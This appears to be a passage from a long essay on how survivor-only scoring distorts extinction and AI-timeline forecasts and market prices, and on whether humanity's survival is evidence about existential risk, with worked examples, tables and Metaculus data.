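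This removes the reason to lie about extinction, but it gives her no reason to tell the truth either. If she reports 0%, 16.7% and 83.3% instead of her true beliefs, the division produces the same numbers, so she gets the same score. As Holzmann and Klar point out, the score does not depend on the total probability that the forecast gives to the region being scored, which here is survival. On a yes-or-no question about extinction, the organiser would divide her reported probability of survival by itself, get 1, and award her the logarithm of 1, which is 0. Every forecaster would receive that score, except one who reported a 100% chance of extinction. That report would require dividing zero by zero, and Allen (2023) warns in *Weighted scoringRules* that scores of this kind are undefined in that case.

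The censored likelihood score fixes this by adding a yes-or-no score for whether the outcome fell inside the region. Holzmann and Klar show that any strictly proper yes-or-no score would work, and the censored score uses the logarithmic one. Here are the two parts of the score for a forecaster who honestly reports 10%, 15% and 75%.

| Outcome | Conditional part | Yes-or-no part | Censored score |
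|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable catastrophe | −1.79 | −0.11 | −1.90 |
| Neither | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| Extinction | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

This repair worked well in the simulation with the extremist. When the region of interest was outcomes above 1.64, the average censored penalty was 0.16 for the perfect forecaster, 0.20 for the unconditional forecaster and 2.21 for the extremist. The extremist no longer benefited from constant alarms, because the yes-or-no part of the score penalised them in the 95% of cases when nothing extreme happened.

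That repair requires somebody to record that an outcome fell outside the region, though not the details. Medical researchers do this routinely. When a five-year trial ends, they don't know when the surviving patients will die, but they can record that those patients outlived the trial. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes how to score forecasts in such cases. The scorer combines all the probability the forecast gives to unobserved dates into a single "censored" outcome, then applies an ordinary proper score. If a patient outlives the trial, a forecaster who gave that a 30% chance is scored on that 30%, however she spread it over later years.

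An organiser of extinction forecasts also wouldn't need to know when or how humanity died out, as long as somebody recorded the extinction and rewarded the forecasters. In the three-way example, the censored score would then equal the ordinary logarithmic score, because only one outcome lies outside the region.

Without that record, the last row of the table disappears. Survivors still lose 0.11 points for reporting a 10% risk of extinction, and nothing offsets that loss, so a forecaster can avoid it only by reporting zero. The yes-or-no part of the censored score, which makes it work in other settings, therefore brings back the incentive to report zero that the conditional score had removed.

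Another simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows that a censored score can mislead even when somebody records every outcome. They drew samples of 100 observations from a distribution in which very high values were fairly common. They compared a forecast that made such values too rare with a better one that was halfway to the truth. When they set the region of interest so high that none of the 100 observations reached it, the worse forecast got the better score because it gave that region less probability. An honest forecast still had the best expected score, and this result arose by chance in a small sample. A larger sample would have included some very high values and exposed the mistake. Keeping extinction records for longer won't help survivors in the same way, because every year they add will be one in which humanity did not die out.

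## How does the distortion reach questions that are not about extinction?

Survivor-only scoring can also distort answers to questions that don't mention extinction, such as when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2040, when the organiser will score the forecasts. She thinks that if it arrives, there is a 20% chance it will kill everyone before the scoring, and she expects no extinction otherwise. Out of 100 such futures, 12 end in extinction, 48 have advanced AI and survivors, and 40 have survivors but no advanced AI. She can be scored only in the 88 futures with survivors, and AI arrives in 48 of those, so her best report is 54.5% even though she believes 60%.

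The same counting works for any event E. The chance that E happens and humanity survives is P(E) × (1 − P(extinction given E)). Dividing by the overall chance of survival gives

P(E given survival) = P(E) × (1 − P(extinction given E)) / (1 − P(extinction))

Here "extinction" means extinction before the organiser settles the question. The weighting theorem applies again, with a weight of zero on every future that ends in extinction. The table shows how the best report falls as AI becomes more dangerous, still assuming there is no extinction risk without AI.

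| Chance of extinction if AI arrives | Best report if she believes 60% | Best report if she believes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 90% |
| 5% | 58.8% | 89.5% |
| 20% | 54.5% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 13.0% | 47.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, no survivor could see advanced AI arrive, so the AI question has become a question about extinction. In the rows above it, people who fear AI have a reason to forecast a later arrival than they expect. If two forecasters both believe advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving, but one thinks it is harmless and the other thinks it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, their best reports are 60% and 42.9% respectively. A reader would probably conclude that they disagree about the pace of technology.

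The incentive to misreport is weaker on these questions than on a direct question about extinction. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster gains about 0.003 points by reporting 54.5% instead of 60%. If the organiser asked her for the chance of extinction, she would gain about 0.013 points by answering zero instead of her actual estimate of 12%.

### A fair contract that costs 60 cents

Prices in betting markets can shift in the same way. An online essay about prediction markets illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 if the roll is 4, 5 or 6, so it should cost 50 cents. Suppose that a roll of 1, which stands in for extinction, cancels the bet and returns the buyer's money. Three of the five remaining outcomes win, so the contract is worth 60 cents.

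The essay then adds a 10% risk that something else cancels the bet, whatever the die shows. The price stays at 60 cents because this risk removes winning and losing rolls in equal proportion. Extinction risk therefore shifts a contract's price only if that risk differs depending on whether the event happens.

A more realistic example in the essay is whether China would invade Taiwan in 2025. The essay guesses that artificial general intelligence had a 15% chance of arriving by the end of that year and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it did, for a total risk of 3%. An invasion would disrupt the supply of advanced chips, which might cut the chance of such AI to 1% and the risk of extinction to 0.2%. The formula then multiplies the price by 0.998 / 0.97, or about 1.03, so a contract that would otherwise cost 9 cents should cost about 9.27 cents. The essay concedes that this difference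 is a poor reward for so much guesswork.

The Taiwan example grew out of a more speculative idea. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Karlin argues that because only worlds that survive can remember their history, we should expect strange events that hold off extinction. The pricing formula requires only that dead bettors neither pay nor collect, so it doesn't depend on this argument.

The effect is small over short periods because the gap between a forecaster's belief and her best report can't exceed the chance of extinction before settlement. Her honest probability for E averages the chance of E if humanity survives and the chance of E if it doesn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Survivor-only scoring drops the second number. If extinction has a 3% chance, that number had 3% of the weight, so dropping it can't move her answer by more than three percentage points. For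 a contract that expires next month, the shift would usually be too small to notice. But if the risk before settlement were 30%, and an invasion would remove it entirely, the 9-cent contract would be worth almost 13 cents.

### Which comes first, and which way does it push?

The essay also describes a market on whether the US president will press a button that launches every nuclear missile exactly three weeks later. Traders think there is a 50% chance that the president will press it, and a 10% chance that everyone will die if that happens. The contract is worth 50 cents, because the market would settle as soon as the president pressed the button, when everyone was still alive to pay. Someone who put the traders' numbers straight into the formula would price it too low, at 47 cents.

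The same applies to AI. If the organiser scores the question on the day advanced AI arrives and the danger comes a year later, the forecaster will get her score in every future, so 60% is again her best report. (This assumes that she would still care about points with perhaps a year to live.)

Even when extinction would come first, it can be hard to tell whether to raise or lower the answer. One example is a market on whether the United States will pass an AI safety law. The law might be a sign of a cautious government that has already reduced the risk in other ways, which would make "yes" more likely among the worlds that survive. But politicians might also pass it in a panic because companies were racing towards something dangerous, which would make "no" more likely among those worlds. The formula depends only on how the law and extinction are correlated, not on whether the law itself makes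 anyone safer.

The distortion is harder still to work out for a severe pandemic. It might delay dangerous AI and so reduce the risk of extinction, but a pandemic that killed half the world's population would also have about a 50% chance of killing the bettor. If she has no heirs and cares only about collecting the money herself, she should count that risk too, and it could easily outweigh the benefit of the delay.

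### Is dying before settlement like getting a refund?

In the die example, a roll of 1 returns the buyer's money, but extinction does not. In most prediction markets, traders pay for a contract when they buy it and can't use that money until they sell or the market settles. The essay's author concedes that the model therefore seems to treat dying before settlement as better than living and losing the bet.

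How much this matters depends on what the buyer would otherwise do with the money. Suppose the forecaster who believes 60% can buy a ticket that pays $1 in 2040 if advanced AI has arrived. If she would otherwise leave her money in the bank until 2040, extinction would make the savings as useless to her as the ticket. She therefore loses nothing extra by buying the ticket if humanity goes extinct, so she can treat it as refundable in that case and pay up to 54.5 cents.

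If she would otherwise spend the money now, she gives up that spending in all 100 futures and wins in only 48. Even if she values a dollar in 2040 as much as a dollar today, the ticket is worth only 48 cents to her. A ticket on "no advanced AI" is likewise worth 40 cents. The two tickets together are certain to pay $1 to any survivor, but she values the pair at 88 cents. If their prices add up to a dollar, she may well buy neither. The market price would then come mostly from people who worry less about extinction or who would have saved the money anyway.

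The essay suggests borrowing the stake and repaying the loan after settlement. With an interest-free loan, she would repay only if she survived, so the ticket would again be worth 54.5 cents to her. But a lender who shared her fears would want about $1.14 back for every dollar lent, to make up for the 12% chance that nobody will be around to repay it. At that rate, she would pay at most 48 cents for the ticket.

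Locked-up stakes can distort long-term prices even if nobody fears extinction, because traders could earn a return on the money elsewhere. Major platforms have started paying interest on open positions to offset this. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the policy in simulated markets with language models as the traders, comparing events four days away with events two years away. The longer wait made prices less accurate, but the bias was only 0.72 percentage points, much smaller than theory and earlier evidence had suggested. Interest of about 14% over the life of the bet could also draw the worried forecaster back into the market. But only survivors would collect it, so she would pay at most 54.5 cents, still below her 60% forecast.

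Two people can bet without locking up any money by agreeing that the loser will pay later. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo (2025) offered such a bet to people who expect superintelligent AI soon. He would pay them $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if a Metaculus question on the subject resolved by the end of 2028. Otherwise, they would pay him the same amount in January 2029.

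These terms would be fair to someone who puts the chance at 50% if payment were certain, but if superintelligent AI arrives, she may not be alive to collect, or Grilo may not be alive to pay. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that a winning bet would be paid, she expects to lose $1,000, and she would have to put the chance of winning at about 56% to break even. Grilo acknowledges the problem and offers to move the deadline. With a deadline by which she thinks the chance is 60%, she would expect to gain $800.

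A later date can't make the bet worthwhile for everyone. JBlack, a commenter on Grilo's offer, predicted that it would find few or no takers, because many people who expect superintelligence soon doubt that civilisation would keep functioning. Someone who thought a winning bet had only a 10% chance of being paid would need to be 91% sure of winning. Grilo agrees that no date would suit someone pessimistic enough, but suspects that people turn him down mainly because they don't really believe in short timelines. A refusal is weak evidence for that, since someone who puts superintelligence by 2028 at 55%, and her chance of being paid if it comes at 80%, does better to decline.

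### When the winner survives but the money doesn't help

A bettor can also survive and win but find that the money is worth much less to her. If she thinks a dollar will be worth half as much in a world with advanced AI, this has the same effect on her best price as a 50% chance that AI will kill her. A belief of 60% then gives a best price of 42.9 cents, as in the table.

Ordinary markets can partly correct this kind of distortion. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* describes an England football fan who, like the farmer betting on drought, wants insurance against a bad result. He thinks England has a 50% chance of winning, but he would gladly pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they lose, and as much as 91 cents in this deliberately extreme example. If everyone felt as he does, the price could end up far from the probability they all believe. But traders who don't care about football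 can profit by betting against him, which pushes the price back towards 50 cents.

Traders who would be indifferent to a nuclear war are harder to find. An Australian who expects his government to survive the war might value a winning ticket more than most people would, but if the market pays in US dollars, the payout may not buy him much.

The stock market during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 may show this effect. American share prices fell by only about 7% and had mostly recovered by the time Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed down. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) point out in *Armageddon and the Stock Market* that traders can normally profit from bad news by selling shares short (selling borrowed shares and buying them back after the price falls). It isn't clear that this works when the bad news could be "near-total obliteration". Moving into cash wouldn't have helped either,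 since cash would also have been useless. The 7% fall may therefore mainly reflect the damage traders expected if the crisis stopped short of annihilation.

But the small fall has other possible explanations. Traders may have thought war was unlikely, as the public apparently did in a Gallup poll a few months later. Burdekin and Siklos add that share prices were already low after a slump that spring, that investors were buying defence stocks, and that people had lived with the threat of nuclear war for years. They also find that rising uncertainty had a significant effect on the worst days for share prices, so the market did not ignore the crisis. One episode isn't enough to tell whether traders saw little danger or saw no way to profit from it.

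### Betting on the policies that might save you

The difference in the value of money can also give pessimists a reason to bet. One online proposal is that people who fear AI should bet that protective policies will pass, such as a moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. They would win money if the policy passes, when they expect to have longer to enjoy it, and lose money if it fails, when they expect to die sooner. This works even if extinction would come after the bet settles, because a bettor who wins in 2030 may want to spend the money over decades.

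Suppose she thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it did. Doubling odds of 1 to 9 gives 2 to 9, so she can pay up to about 18 cents for a ticket that pays $1. Someone who also believes 10%, but doesn't expect the policy to affect the value of money, will sell at any price above 10 cents. Both can expect to gain from the trade even though they agree on the moratorium's chances, and the seller doesn't need a view about extinction.

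One reply to the proposal is that money may do the most good if a decent policy passes or narrowly fails, with more work still to do. If excellent policies pass, there may be little danger left for extra money to reduce. If nothing comes close to passing, the money may come too late to help. A bettor who wants to spend her winnings on reducing the risk may therefore struggle to tell which side to take. The proposal was about money that people spend on themselves, for which "yes" is the more natural bet. But even then, if AI goes very well, it might make most goods so cheap that winning the bet hardly matters.

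Other commenters pointed out that money tied up in a bet can't fund a campaign for the moratorium, and that a $100 bet that it will pass gives opponents $100 to win by blocking it.

The bets also make the market a less useful guide to whether the policy will pass. If the price is 18 cents, traders may think the moratorium has an 18% chance, or that it has a 10% chance and their winnings would be worth twice as much if it passed. One commenter wondered whether comparing many such markets could reveal how likely the crowd thinks extinction is. That would require a separate estimate of each policy's chances, from people whose answers didn't depend on whether they expected to live.

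## Why do optimists lead every surviving track record, and does survival prove them right?

Suppose the true chance of extinction by some deadline is 10%, and three forecasters report 0.1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows their squared errors (1 minus the Brier score), so lower numbers are better.

| Reported chance of extinction | Error if humanity survives | Error if it does not | Average over all worlds |
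|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.0998 |
| 10% (the true risk) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The accurate forecaster has the lowest average error, but she doesn't come first in either outcome. Out of ten worlds in this position, humanity would survive in nine on average, and in each of those the optimist would rank first, the accurate forecaster second and the pessimist last. The order would be reversed in the tenth world, where nobody would survive to compare the forecasts.

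A single result normally favours whoever leaned furthest towards it. After one dry day, someone who said 0.1% chance of rain is ahead of someone who said 10%, even if 10% was the better forecast. But if it rains just once in the first 19 days, a forecaster who said 10% every day will finish ahead of one who said 0.1% every day. A ranking of extinction forecasters can never be corrected this way, because their forecasts are scored only if humanity survives.

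### How a small lead grows

Asking more questions usually helps separate skill from luck, but not when forecasts are scored only if humanity survives. If an organiser asks about extinction every decade and the true risk is 10% each time, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten decades. In every world where it does, the optimist's total error is about 0.00001, the accurate forecaster's is 0.10 and the pessimist's is 2.5. The ranking is the same as after one decade, but the gaps are ten times as wide, so readers who sensibly trust long track records more than short ones would trust the optimist even more.

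The lead matters more if it affects how much each forecaster's opinion counts. Suppose a website combines the three forecasts into a crowd forecast, weighting them equally at first. After each question, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave to what happened.

| Questions survived | Optimist's weight | Accurate forecaster's weight | Pessimist's weight | Crowd forecast |
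|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 37.5% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 73.9% | 26.0% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The crowd forecast starts at twice the true risk and falls to about a quarter of it after ten questions, although the risk never changes and nobody learns anything about asteroids or pandemics.

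A market does the same thing with money. Suppose each forecaster has $100 and divides it between tickets on extinction and tickets on survival in proportion to her beliefs, even though someone who cared only about money would never buy an extinction ticket. The pessimist, for example, puts $50 on each. The extinction ticket sells for about 20 cents. If humanity survives, the optimist ends up with about $125, the accurate forecaster with $112.50 and the pessimist with $62.50. Their shares of the money now match the weights in the table's second row. If they bet the same way again, the extinction ticket will sell for about 14 cents, because the pessimist has less money to bet, though her beliefs haven't changed. She may also get tired of losing and leave, which would lower the price further.

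### How far should survival move us?

In that example, the true risk was 10% by assumption, so we could see that the crowd was going wrong. Real readers don't know the true risk, and survival is some evidence about it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of that evidence. To update the odds between two hypotheses, multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities that each hypothesis gave to what happened. A forecast of a 1% risk gave survival a probability of 99%, and a forecast of 20% gave it 80%, so survival favours the first by

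0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24 to 1

Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally plausible should now give the lower one a 55% probability of being right. The leaderboard makes the result look far more decisive, because the pessimist's squared error of 0.04 is 400 times the optimist's 0.0001.

Extinction would have favoured the 20% forecast by 20 to 1. On ordinary questions about rare events, the evidence usually shifts slightly towards the optimists each time the event doesn't happen, and sharply back when it occasionally does. With extinction, people can only ever observe the small shifts towards the optimists, because nobody would be left to observe the large one.

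Those steps add up, so after ten rounds of the same disagreement, survival favours the 1% forecast by 8.4 to 1, and after 22 rounds by more than 100 to 1. But a question about extinction by 2100 is only one round, and most of it hasn't happened yet. If the danger is spread evenly over 75 years, surviving the first ten favours the 1% forecast by only about 1.03 to 1. If the pessimist expects the danger to come after 2050, reaching 2050 is no evidence of who is right, because she expected that too.

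A record with no catastrophes is much better at ruling out a high annual risk than at distinguishing between two low ones. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower our estimates of the risk. If the annual risk were 5%, the chance of getting through 62 years without a war would be only 4%. At 1% it would be 54%, and at 0.1% it would be 94%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 5%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by less than two to one.

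The starting odds matter too. Dynomight imagines taking up chainsaw juggling and announcing after a few months that it must be safe. If the hobby carried a 1% chance of death every weekend, the juggler would still have an 88% chance of surviving three months, so surviving that long can't outweigh everything else we know about chainsaws.

A similar problem affects arguments from past false alarms. *AI risk and survivorship bias* criticises people, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argue that AI is probably safe because others overestimated the danger of technologies we now use safely. It objects that this comparison leaves out technologies that turned out to be unsafe. Every past extinction warning that anyone can look up was followed by survival, so for extinction the selection is complete. Survival is still evidence about the dangers in those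 warnings. If pessimists put the risk at 20% on ten past occasions and optimists put it at 1%, surviving all ten favours the optimists' estimates by 8.4 to 1. This tells us less about a new danger unless the pessimists are reasoning about it in the same way.

The website's weights followed Bayes' theorem exactly, but the crowd's final forecast of 2.7% was too low because the true risk in its world was 10%. Suppose instead that a third of possible worlds have a risk of 0.1% per decade, a third have 10% and a third have 50%. Of the worlds that still have people after ten decades, 74% are the 0.1% kind. People who don't know which kind they live in are right to give the optimist about 74% of the weight, even though this will mislead about a quarter of them.

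All this assumes that forecasters report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the risk is 30% but reports 0.1% to get a better score, survival supports the number she reported but doesn't support her judgement.

### Could anyone have seen a different result?

Some people reject even this modest update. *We live in the luckiest timeline* argues that survival gives us "basically zero insight" into existential risk, because we can only be alive in worlds where humanity survived.

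*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed the best-known version of this worry for natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose risk scientists estimate partly from the geological record. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption and survivors, and 45 have no one left. Survivors find an eruption in 5 of 55 histories, or 1 in 11, although the true chance is 1 in 2, so the record understates the risk by a factor of 5.5.

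The deadlier the eruption, the larger the factor. If such eruptions always killed everyone, survivors would find none in their past, however frequent the eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this to particle accelerators. The physicists Hut and Rees had argued that accelerators were unlikely to set off a disaster that would destroy the planet, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should give us no comfort, because nobody would be here to observe a history in which such a collision had destroyed the Earth.

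Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 5.5 but argues that it describes what survivors would probably see if the true chance were 1 in 2, whereas survivors need to infer the true chance from what they see. In an imaginary set of 200,000 planets, each with 11 periods of history, half have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period and half have a 1 in 11 chance. Each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet.

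| | Chance of eruption 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planets with survivors after 11 periods | 139 | 39,100 |
| Those with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

On the dangerous planets, survivors find an average of one eruption in 11 periods, so their record understates the risk by a factor of 5.5, as Ćirković and colleagues calculated. But there are hardly any such survivors. Among planets whose survivors find exactly one eruption in their past, the safer kind outnumber the dangerous kind by about 72 to 1, so people who find that record have good reason to believe it.

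Thomas describes this as two effects that cancel out. Once we know that life has survived, the observed frequency of eruptions points to a higher true rate. But survival itself points to a lower rate, and someone who considers only the first effect neglects the base rate. The deadliness of eruptions does not affect the ratio. If no eruption were ever fatal, each cell of the bottom row would hold ten times as many planets, and the ratio would still be 72 to 1.

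A more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* gives the same answer. In this model, k of N possible disasters happened, none of them fatal, and every possible rate starts out equally likely. By its formula, the most likely rate is then k/N, the observed frequency.

The same reasoning applies if every eruption is fatal. After 11 periods, about 35,000 of the safer planets would still have survivors, compared with about 49 of the dangerous ones. A clean record would therefore favour the lower rate by more than 700 to 1, even though every survivor would see a clean record.

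Thomas answers the objection that survivors could not have found anything else by comparing two studies of the Mediterranean diet. In the first, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he went looking for people who had lived to 100. In the second, he picks ten people at random when they are young, and they all reach 100. That would be strong evidence for the diet. The people he finds at 100 are bound to be alive in both studies, so the strength of the evidence depends on whether he chose them because they had survived.

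Thomas uses two imaginary observers to consider whether our planet was chosen because it had survived. Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could have prevented his birth, and Jill studies Earth from the safety of Mars. Jill could have found Earth dead, so she clearly learns something when she finds it alive. If she and Jack share everything they know about Earth's history, they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

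The claim that survival is no evidence also leads to bad decisions. Suppose one plane crashes on 999 of every 1,000 flights and another crashes on one in 1,000. You board one at random, land safely and have to fly home. Travellers who plan to keep the same plane have about a 50% chance of surviving both flights, while those who plan to switch have about a 0.1% chance. You should therefore fly home in the plane you came in, but if your survival were no evidence of which plane is safer, you would have no reason to prefer it.

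*Anthropically Blind* (King, 2023) makes a related argument with a scoring rule. A coin either always lands on "zero" or lands on "zero" or "one" with equal chance, and you think these two possibilities are equally likely. If it lands on "one", you die. Before each flip you state the probability of "one", and a friend receives cookies in proportion to your Brier score, whether you live or die. After seven zeros, someone who thinks survival is no evidence would still say 25%. The forecast that gets your friend the most cookies is 1 in 258, or about 0.4%, which is what Bayes' theorem gives.

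If your friend got the cookies only when you survived, you would do best to report zero risk, but that wouldn't be a reason to ignore your survival when deciding what to believe.

Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, finds that the two main rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree that survival is evidence of lower risk. She imagines a world in which a cold war would have either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely before anyone considers who is alive to ask. If humanity survives the cold war, the lower risk becomes 90 times as likely as the higher one under both theories, so the chance that the danger was high falls from 50% to about 1.1%.

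A defender of the anthropic shadow could still suppose that there are many inhabited planets, and that we should think of ourselves as a random choice from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history as we do. Somebody would then be at our stage almost whatever the risk, so we would learn little about the risk from being here. But the defender would have to justify choosing that group and explain how to match stages of history across planets. Thomas admits that his own position also depends on a disputed choice. He thinks that people in ordinary situations should believe the known chances, such as 50% for a fair coin, without first asking how the result might affect the number of people who exist. The critics of the shadow still have the better argument, because giving up that principle would make ordinary reasoning about coins depend on speculation about population.

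In at least one case, the practical difference is also small. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow when estimating how often a cosmic event might destroy planets like ours. They used Earth's fairly late formation as evidence instead of its survival. If such events were common, observers would be more likely to find themselves on a planet that formed early. They ruled out, at 95% confidence, an average of more than one event every 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that counting the time without a disaster would give a limit of one every 4.5 billion years, which differs by less than a factor of two.

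### What near misses add

A leaderboard records only whether humanity survived, but people also know something about how it survived. Suppose the optimist puts the chance of a close call in the next decade at 4%, the pessimist puts it at 80%, and both think a close call has a 25% chance of ending in extinction. Their forecasts of extinction are then 1% and 20%, as before.

| What happens | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability | Which forecast it favours |
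|---|---|---|---|
| No close call | 96% | 20% | The optimist's, by 4.8 to 1 |
| A close call that humanity survives | 3% | 60% | The pessimist's, by 20 to 1 |
| Extinction | 1% | 20% | The pessimist's, by 20 to 1, but nobody is left to know |

If we look only at whether humanity survived, we add the first two rows and get the same 99% against 80% as before. Taking close calls into account can reverse the conclusion. A survived close call is as strong a reason to believe this pessimist as extinction would have been, and people are still alive to act on it, but the optimist would still lead the leaderboard.

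The cryptographer Martin Hellman illustrates this point about nuclear war with a coin that has landed on tails 66 times in a row. The coin is probably heavily weighted towards tails if it fell flat every time, but it may not be if it sometimes teetered on its edge first. He counts the Cuban Missile Crisis as a toss that teetered, since President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

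But a near miss can also favour the optimist. Suppose both forecasters had put the chance of a disaster at 80%, but the optimist gave it a 1.25% chance of causing extinction and the pessimist 25%. Their overall extinction forecasts would again be 1% and 20%, but surviving the disaster would now favour the optimist by 1.3 to 1. Survived disasters can therefore raise our estimate of how often disasters happen while lowering our estimate of how deadly they are. The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* shows the second effect. If we start by treating every level of deadliness as equally plausible, our average estimate of the chance that a disaster causes extinction is 50%. Surviving two disasters lowers it to 25%, and surviving ten lowers it to about 8%.

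The two effects work in opposite directions in arguments about the Cold War. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, considers the near misses that she would have given a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. There are so many that peace starts to look very surprising, which makes her doubt her estimates. Her guest, the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees that such estimates may be wrong if they add up to a very large total. The post proposes another explanation, that we see an improbable run of good luck because nobody is around to see the alternatives.

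If there had been ten near misses, each with a 25% chance of war, humanity would have had a 5.6% chance of avoiding war every time. With a 2% chance of war each time, it would have had an 82% chance. Avoiding war all ten times therefore favours the 2% estimate over the 25% estimate by about 15 to 1. That supports Galef's doubts about her estimates, unless there is strong independent evidence that the near misses were that dangerous.

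Such evidence could come from how often near misses turn into accidents in other fields. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* puts the ratio at about 100 close calls for every actual event. At that rate, it would take 69 nuclear near misses for the cumulative chance of war to reach 50%. The post argues that the past risk was very high, but only by assuming there were many more near misses than we know about. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a near miss. A false alarm that an officer dismisses within a minute is less dangerous than a two-week standoff between superpowers, and a ratio taken from other fields may not apply to either.

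*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* treats the long list of nuclear close calls as a sign that the record of survival is misleading. The list is a good reason to take the threat seriously, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow, and a reason to doubt that leaders had the danger under control. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) warns against overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled and examines how people have failed to learn from past crises. If a crisis ended well by luck, counting it as a success for crisis management would make the next one more dangerous.

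We can also check how much selection could be hiding. Taylor relays Michael Vassar's point that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone, and that the survivors would rebuild. If such wars were common, they would leave many witnesses, so most people born into a world with nuclear weapons should find one in their history. We know of many close calls but no full-scale nuclear war, and selection can't explain why the survivable ones are missing.

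## Do real forecasters shade their answers toward zero?

The clearest sign that anyone has thought of shading a forecast this way, by reporting a lower risk than they believe, is the Metaculus user's joking advice to give the lowest possible probability of extinction by 2100. We can't tell how many people followed it. The commenter who objected that points in 2100 would be worthless thought the advice might make some sense with a shorter deadline, but was reluctant to discuss the matter in public. A warning might teach forecasters the trick, or convince them that everyone else was already using it.

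*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* collects other reasons that Linch, the forecaster who had quoted the joke, gave for distrusting these numbers. Nobody has an incentive to do well on such questions, the feedback is terrible, and a single serious comment by Linch had arguably moved the crowd's estimate by about 10%. A joke might therefore move the estimate too.

Metaculus relies on its users' honesty when extinction biases the incentives. Someone speaking for the site said in a public discussion of prediction markets that it encourages people to predict their true beliefs on such questions. It was stricter with a question about whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, reports from that February were so unclear that the question could afterwards only resolve "yes" or go unscored. This gave forecasters a reason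 to answer "yes" with confidence, so the administrators ended the question without scoring anyone. The extinction question is still open, although it has the same fault in reverse, since forecasters can be scored only if the answer is "no".

Under the site's current rules, though, most people would gain little by shading. Metaculus points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the logarithmic score of a correct forecast. On the site's Baseline scale, if humanity survives, someone who believes the risk is 1% scores about 1.3 points more by entering the minimum of 0.1% than by entering 1%. Someone who believes the risk is 20% gains about 32 points by entering the minimum, more than twice the average score on a yes-or-no question.

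Even those 32 points are hard to collect. Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question, which here runs from 2017 to 2100, and by default it withdraws a forecast after a tenth of that time unless the user confirms it. A forecaster who entered 0.1% and never came back would gain about 3 points instead of 32.

The published figure also shows that most users aren't forecasting only for points. The Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, was 1% on jzima's extinction question in November 2025. At least half of the weighted forecasts were therefore about 1% or higher, whereas anyone who wanted only points would have entered 0.1%.

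That doesn't rule out a dishonest minority, or a majority who shade their answers a little. If 30 out of 100 forecasters entered the minimum, the median would be roughly the 20th lowest of the other 70 answers instead of the 35th. Those two answers could be far apart when forecasters disagree as widely as they do about extinction.

### Two ways of asking Metaculus about extinction

Another way to look for shading is to compare forecasts on the direct question with forecasts on questions that survivors could score, such as those in Metaculus's Ragnarök series. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asks about a fall of that size within five years. Other questions cover the cause of such a catastrophe and whether it would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying the probabilities gives an implied forecast of near-extinction.

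*Is it so much to ask* reports that the series at one point implied a 12.16% chance of a fall of more than 95% by 2100, while the direct question stood at 0.3%. This fortyfold gap is in the direction that shading would produce. Survivor-only scoring makes the minimum the best answer to the direct question, but it barely changes the best answers to the others. Suppose someone believes that an AI catastrophe would have a 22% chance of killing 95% of people, and that 22% of those cases would end in extinction. Her best report on the 95% question is still 18%.

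However, the two figures are for different events. If 95% of people died, about 400 million would be left, and they might recover. Metaculus has a separate question on whether extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall below 400 million, and in November 2025 the forecast was 22%. Multiplying 12.16% by 22% gives about 2.7%, so the wording accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it.

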